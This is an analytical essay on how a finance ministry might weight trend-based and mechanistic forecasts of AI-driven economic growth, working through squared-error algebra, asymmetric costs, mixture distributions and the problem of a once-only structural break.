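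*Model Combination and Adjustment*, an essay on forecasting, recommends weighting several comparisons with past cases and then adjusting the result for what one knows about causes. It quotes two people who would each rely much more on one of these two steps. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks comparisons with the past fail when the underlying causes change, and would instead reason loosely about the new causes. The economist Robin Hanson replies that new theories are far too easy to invent, so people should rely on concepts that have already proved useful in familiar cases.

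Another option is to build one model that uses both kinds of evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this approach as promising and gives as an example Epoch AI's GATE model, which combines trends in AI capabilities with a model of how AI spreads through the economy. Hendry and Clements would call this pooling information, and they don't expect it to beat pooling forecasts after an own-equation break.

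The reasons these forecasters give don't come from the econometrics of structural breaks. Hendry and Clements were writing about ordinary macroeconomic forecasts, so using their result to justify mixing trend and mechanistic forecasts of AI-driven growth is an inference that needs its own argument.

### Which kind of break automation would be

Averaging protects best against an outside-variable break, and whether automation would cause one seems to depend on how far automation goes. In the model of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), as long as some tasks still need people, those tasks limit output, and long-run growth depends on technology that makes the people doing them more productive. Partial automation can raise growth for a while, but it doesn't change what determines long-run growth, so the break it causes looks like an outside-variable break.

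If machines can do every task, the bottleneck disappears, and long-run growth becomes proportional to the growth of computing power and robots. This changes the equation for growth, so it is an own-equation break. According to the paper, growth could rise tenfold or more only with full automation. The case for averaging is therefore stronger for a moderate acceleration than for an explosive one, but people worry most about missing the explosive one.

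An own-equation break makes every forecast fail in the same direction only if no forecaster has modelled it. If one model in the pool includes full automation, it can be right while the trend forecast is wrong. Suppose the trend forecast is 2%, the mechanistic forecast is 15%, and growth turns out to be 15%. The trend forecast is too low by 13 points and the equal-weight average by 6.5, so averaging cuts the squared error from 169 to 42.25. All of this protection comes from the mechanistic model, so if that model assumes people will keep doing physical work and robots take over that work too, both forecasts could be too low.

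The two cases also differ in timing. In Hendry and Clements's algebra, the wage forecaster can already see that wages have risen. A mechanistic forecaster looking twenty years ahead can't see how much work AI will be doing by then, so she has to forecast that too. Even if she gets the growth equation right, her growth forecast could be badly wrong if AI progresses more slowly than she assumed. The econometric result can't be used to judge how accurate such forecasts are.

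### An equal average of 2% and 15%

The equal-weight average of 2% and 15% is 8.5%. It is more accurate than both forecasts only if growth is between 5.25% and 11.75%, the middle half of the range between them.

| Actual growth | Squared error of 2% forecast | Squared error of 8.5% average | Squared error of 15% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 42.25 | 169 |
| 5% | 9 | 12.25 | 100 |
| 8% | 36 | 0.25 | 49 |
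| 12% | 100 | 12.25 | 9 |
| 15% | 169 | 42.25 | 0 |

Growth of 5% would be a historic acceleration, more than double the old trend, but the trend forecast, which ignores AI, would still be closer than the average. The two errors have opposite signs, but the mechanistic forecast's error is 10 points, more than three times the trend forecast's 3. In every row, the average is at least as accurate as the worse of the two forecasts, as it must be algebraically.

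The economists surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* mostly expect growth below the range of 5.25% to 11.75%. Even in the survey's "rapid" scenario for AI progress, their median forecast for 2050 is growth of 3.5% a year, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%. If growth were 3.5%, the trend forecast would miss by 1.5 percentage points and the average by 5. In simulations with GATE, by contrast, Epoch AI found that the world economy grows by 12% a year once AI has automated 40% of tasks, even after adding three features that slow growth. At 12%, the mechanistic forecast would be slightly closer than the average.

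Average growth over twenty years is more likely to fall between the two forecasts than growth in a particular year, because the break could come partway through. If growth stays at 2% for ten years and then runs at 15% for ten, the twenty-year average is 8.3%, close to the equal-weight combined forecast. With a single jump from 2% to 15%, the combined forecast is more accurate than either individual forecast if fast growth lasts between 6 and 15 of the twenty years. The premise that errors offset is therefore more plausible for a long-run average, but it still fails if the acceleration never comes or comes almost at once.

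### Two possible worlds

People often expect AI either to transform the economy or to leave growth roughly where it was, rather than something in between. On that view, the trend and mechanistic forecasts describe mutually exclusive outcomes, and the ministry needs to consider how likely each one is.

Suppose growth will be 15% with probability p and 2% otherwise. If the ministry puts weight w on the 15% forecast, its combined forecast is 2 + 13w. It is too high by 13w in the slow world and too low by 13(1 − w) in the fast one. The expected squared error is

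169 × [(1 − p)w² + p(1 − w)²]

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting terms gives

169 × [(w − p)² + p(1 − p)]

The ministry can't change the second term, which is the uncertainty about which world it is in. The first term is smallest when w equals p, so under squared error the best weight on the fast forecast is the probability of the fast world.

With zero weight, the expected squared error is 169p. A positive weight w lowers it if (w − p)² is less than p², which is true for any w below 2p. The figures below assume that p is 10%.

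| Weight on 15% forecast | Combined forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 16.90 |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 15.21 |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 16.90 |
| 0.5 | 8.5% | 42.25 |

If fast growth has a 10% chance, giving the mechanistic forecast a weight of 10% reduces the expected squared error by a tenth compared with ignoring that forecast. A weight of 20% is no better than ignoring it, and equal weights make the expected squared error two and a half times as large as ignoring it does. Someone who thinks fast growth has a 10% chance therefore has a reason to give the mechanistic forecast some weight, but less than half. Equal weights beat zero weight only if the chance of fast growth is above 25%, and beat full reliance on the mechanistic forecast only if that chance is below 75%.

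The benefit is also small. Even the best weight removes only a fraction p of the trend forecast's expected squared error, so with p at 10%, nine tenths of the error remains. If the fast world arrives, the ministry's forecast of 3.3% will be 11.7 percentage points too low. Combining forecasts therefore gives very little protection against the break, though it also adds little error if the break doesn't come.

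A weight of 10% does no worse than zero weight as long as p is at least 5%. So if the ministry thinks p is between 5% and 20%, it can choose 10% without estimating p more precisely.

### Where the probability comes from

This algebra cannot determine p. Hendry and Clements compare equal weights with weights from past errors, and neither set of weights contains information about how likely full automation is. In this example, equal weights are best only if p is exactly one half, so choosing them is not neutral.

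A ministry that refuses to name a probability could choose the weight that minimises its largest possible squared error. That weight is one half, because the squared error is then 42.25 in both worlds. But if p is really 1%, ignoring the mechanistic view would give an expected squared error of 1.69, and equal weights would give 25 times as much.

In the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14% and the moderate one 47%. The 14% shouldn't be used as p, because the scenario describes what AI can do by 2030, and few of the economists expect it to bring growth anywhere near 15%. Their growth forecasts can be used instead to work out an implied weight. The ministry would match their overall forecast of 2.5% by putting a weight of about 4% on the 15% forecast, and their 3.5% forecast for the rapid scenario by putting a weight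 of about 12% on it. These weights are rough, since a median isn't a mean and the economists may have had quite different worlds in mind.

In the survey, the economists disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will improve. Better forecasts of AI progress would therefore settle only part of the disagreement over p.

An older survey that Davidson discusses points to a much lower probability. All its experts gave at least a 90% chance that output per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100. Their average forecast was 2.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation puts the probability of growth above 5% at less than 0.5%. But Davidson notes that the experts didn't consider themselves specialists in such forecasts, and that nobody reminded them of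 the longer history of acceleration, mentioned advanced AI or asked about extreme outcomes. By contrast, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100, with a threshold of 30% a year, at roughly 50% if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour.

The fourth premise, that nobody knows which view will fail, is true but can mislead when estimates are this far apart. A forecaster can be uncertain and still think one failure far more likely than the other, and the weights should reflect that difference.

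### When errors have different costs

Squared error penalizes a forecast that is 5 points too high as much as one that is 5 points too low, but a ministry may not consider the two equally bad. If it forecasts 15% growth and gets 2%, it may borrow against tax revenue that never arrives. If it forecasts 2% and gets 15%, it will have more revenue than planned but may be unprepared for a collapse in demand for office workers.

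Monostoriné Grolmusz (2023), in *Optimal forecast combination under asymmetric loss and regime-switching*, derives combination weights for a forecaster with unequal costs in an economy that moves between regimes. She multiplies the squared error by one number when the forecast is too low and by another when it is too high. Applied to the two-world example, with c for the cost of a squared point of underprediction relative to overprediction, her loss function gives a best weight of

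pc / (pc + 1 − p)

With p at 10%, the weight changes a good deal.

| Cost of forecasting too low, relative to too high | Best weight on 15% forecast | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| Equal | 10% | 3.3% |
| Three times | 25% | 5.25% |
| Nine times | 50% | 8.5% |

Equal weights are therefore best for someone who gives fast growth a 10% chance only if missing it would be nine times as harmful as wrongly predicting it. That is plausible for some decisions, such as whether to prepare an emergency income scheme. It would be hard to defend for a budget, where overestimating growth is usually the more dangerous mistake. The same ministry could reasonably use 2.5% for one purpose and 8.5% for the other without changing its estimate of the probability of fast growth. It should explain why the figures differ, because outsiders will otherwise take either one as what the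 ministry expects.

Monostoriné Grolmusz's method also requires p. The forecaster has to estimate or assume the probability of moving from one regime to another, and no economy has yet moved into a largely automated regime.

The case for giving the mechanistic view some weight also depends on squaring the errors. Suppose instead that harm rises in proportion to the error, so that a miss of 10 points is twice as bad as a miss of 5. The expected absolute error is then 13 × [p + (1 − 2p)w]. For any p below one half, this increases with w, so the best weight is zero. With p at 10%, the expected error is 1.3 points for the trend forecast alone and 2.34 points with a weight of 10% on the mechanistic view. The ministry should insure against the fast world only if large errors do disproportionate harm. That seems likely for public finances and employment, where people can absorb small surprises more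 easily than large ones, but it doesn't follow from the results on combining forecasts.

### Why a single growth rate can mislead

In the two-world example, growth is never 8.5%. A ministry that planned for 8.5% would have the wrong number of power stations, tax rates and retraining budget in either world. Averaging published scenarios can also give a growth rate far from all of them. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several AI scenarios with a historical trend of 2.07% a year. In one, based on Acemoglu's study, AI adds 0.12 percentage points a year. In another, it adds 0.68 points a year for a decade, after which growth returns to trend. In a third, based on the writings of the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, growth reaches 30% a year. The average of the three growth rates is nearly 12%, about 18 points below the fastest scenario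 and 9 points above the next.

Averaging growth rates also understates the expected size of the economy. After twenty years, an economy that grows by 2% a year is 1.5 times its original size, and one that grows by 15% a year is 16.4 times its original size. With a 10% chance of the faster growth, the expected size is about 3.0 times the original. Growth at the average rate of 3.3% would make the economy only 1.9 times as large, and reaching 3.0 would require growth of 5.6% a year. The ministry's best forecasts of the growth rate and of the economy's size therefore don't match, though both follow from the same beliefs.

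A mixture of distributions avoids much of this. Suppose growth has a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 point in the slow world, and a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 3 points in the fast world. The table compares a mixture that puts 10% weight on the fast world with a single normal distribution that has the same mean (3.3%) and standard deviation (4.1 points).

| Growth | Probability in the mixture | Probability in the single normal distribution |
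|---|---|---|
| Below 0% | 2% | 21% |
| 0–5% | 88% | 45% |
| 5–10% | 0.6% | 29% |
| Above 10% | 9.5% | 5% |

The mixture keeps the two groups of outcomes separate and shows how likely each one is. With the single distribution, a planner would worry far too much about a shrinking economy, prepare for moderate acceleration that almost certainly won't happen, and underestimate the chance of very fast growth by nearly half. The planner therefore needs the whole distribution, or at least the two forecasts and their weights, rather than an average with a margin of error.

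CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, recommends mixtures for forecasts of AI progress and credits the idea to the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Its example, however, blurs the distinction between mixing forecasts and averaging them. One method predicts 3–4 years between major breakthroughs and another predicts 1.5–2 years, and the chapter suggests that a combined model might predict 2–3 years, with wider intervals. A mixture would give 2–3 years a low probability, because that range is exactly the gap between the two forecasts.

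A mixture has its own weakness because it assumes that one of its components is right. A reader of *Model Combination and Adjustment* cites a 2011 study by Monteith and colleagues, which attributes the poor results of Bayesian averaging in practice to this assumption. In the table, growth of 5–10% has a probability of only 0.6% because neither forecaster expected it. If AI might automate office work while construction and energy hold back the rest of the economy, or if the acceleration might start halfway through the twenty years, the ministry should add a weighted component for that case. Otherwise the low probability for the middle of the range will look like a precise estimate, even though the forecasters left those outcomes out.

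### A break that happens only once

The most direct objection to applying the insurance argument to AI is that Hendry and Clements's average beats every model only "on average over repeated forecasting episodes", while the automation of most human work would happen at most once. If the trend forecaster is right, the ministry will have no later episode in which to recover the accuracy it lost by giving weight to her rival's forecast.

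Revising the forecast every year doesn't solve this, because twenty annual forecasts made before the acceleration all depend on the same unknown event and so have nearly the same error.

The objection holds against the original argument, but the two-world calculation doesn't rely on repetition. It uses a probability and the harm each error would do, much as a family does when it insures its house against a fire that will probably never happen. A person who gives fast growth a 10% chance, and who thinks squared error is a fair measure of harm, should give it a weight of 10% even if she forecasts only once. An insurer with thousands of policies can learn whether its premiums were right, but the ministry, with only one forecast, will never find out whether 10% was a good estimate.

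### No record in the new regime

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu caution that predictions of explosive growth rely on economic models in conditions where no one has seen them work. A critic could conclude that the mechanistic view deserves no weight until it has a track record.

However, the trend view has no record in a largely automated economy either. Its excellent record comes from an economy where people do most of the work. That record helps us estimate how likely those conditions are to continue, but not what happens if they end. Davidson describes the opposite case, in which models where growth keeps accelerating fit much of the data before 1880, then predicted growth that was far too fast once higher output no longer led to more people. He adds that economists usually design growth models for limited conditions, so such failures shouldn't be surprising.

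The history of computer chips shows what understanding a mechanism can add to a forecast when a trend is about to end. The speed of a single processor rose steadily for decades, and a forecaster could have done very well by extending the trend until it stalled around 2004. In the comments on *Model Combination and Adjustment*, a researcher who had gone through the industry's technical roadmaps reports that they identified the main cause, electric current leaking from shrinking transistors, well in advance and dated it quite accurately. Yet the roadmaps kept listing future speeds that were much too high until the 2007 edition, though they describe these figures as targets, not predictions. The researcher found warnings that progress might stall but no one who had predicted that it would.

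That is one case, chosen with hindsight, and its mechanism was physical and could be measured by engineers in a laboratory. Still, it suggests that people who understand the causes can see a break coming without knowing its size, and may keep extending the trend anyway. For AI, the absence of a record is a reason to keep p modest and to judge it from inputs that economists can already measure, but it doesn't show that p is zero.

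### A model that is badly wrong

Adding a model to an average helps only if the model contains some truth. Qian and colleagues warn that one poor forecast can spoil a simple average, and Hendry and Clements suggest using trimmed means or medians for this reason. Trimming would probably remove a forecast of 15% growth.

This advice works against insurance in the present case. Suppose the ministry collects nine forecasts of 2% and one of 15%. The mean is 3.3%, but the median and the trimmed mean are both 2%. Trimming has removed the only model that allowed for the break. That is right if the 15% came from a spreadsheet error, but wrong if it came from the only forecaster who had thought about automated research. We can't tell which from the forecast's distance from the others, so somebody has to examine its assumptions.

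A mechanistic model can also be right that growth will speed up but wrong about how much. If growth in the fast world is 5% instead of 15%, it rises by only 3 of the 13 points between the forecasts. With p at 10%, the best weight on the 15% forecast then falls from 10% to 2.3%, and any weight above 4.6% is worse than no weight. The ministry could also correct the model's growth rate to 5% and give it a weight of 10%, which produces the same combined forecast of 2.3%. The correction is better if the ministry publishes a mixture, because the mixture would otherwise include a world with 15% growth, which nobody expects.

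The objection is therefore right about equal weights and about models with no credible mechanism. A weight close to p already limits a doubtful model's influence on the forecast. Excluding the model completely is justified when p is so small that the gain wouldn't be worth the effort of maintaining it.

### Insurance for any theory at all

The formula that gives weight to a 10% chance of 15% growth also gives a weight of 1% to a 1% chance of 1,000% growth, which raises the ministry's forecast from 2% to about 12%. The best weight raises the forecast by p times the distance between the two forecasts, so at a given probability, a more extreme claim has more influence. The insurance argument doesn't limit this effect, so someone could move the forecast as far as they liked by inventing a more extreme theory.

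The defence against extreme theories has to come from the probabilities assigned to them. A blog post by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2014) describes weighing many perspectives by how robust each one is, often with a higher bar for those with stranger implications for action. In the formula, p should fall as the predicted growth rate rises, and it must fall faster than the distance from the trend grows if extreme theories are to matter less than moderate ones. The 1,000% theory is about 77 times as far from the trend as the 15% forecast, so its probability must be below roughly 0.13% for it to move the ministry's forecast by less than the 1.3 points that the 15% forecast does. Few people would object to a probability that low for a theory without a worked-out mechanism.

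The probabilities also have to add up to one, so adding a theory reduces the weight on the others, and some theories predict a collapse or slower growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting growth to stay near 5% until AI suddenly kills everyone. Others expect an investment bust or slow stagnation. A ministry that insures against every possible acceleration and no possible collapse is favouring one set of theories rather than hedging its uncertainty.

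The 15% forecast is better supported than an invented theory because other researchers can check its equations and compare its inputs with data. That is a reason to take p seriously, though people who have studied the same models still disagree about whether p is nearer 1% or 30%.
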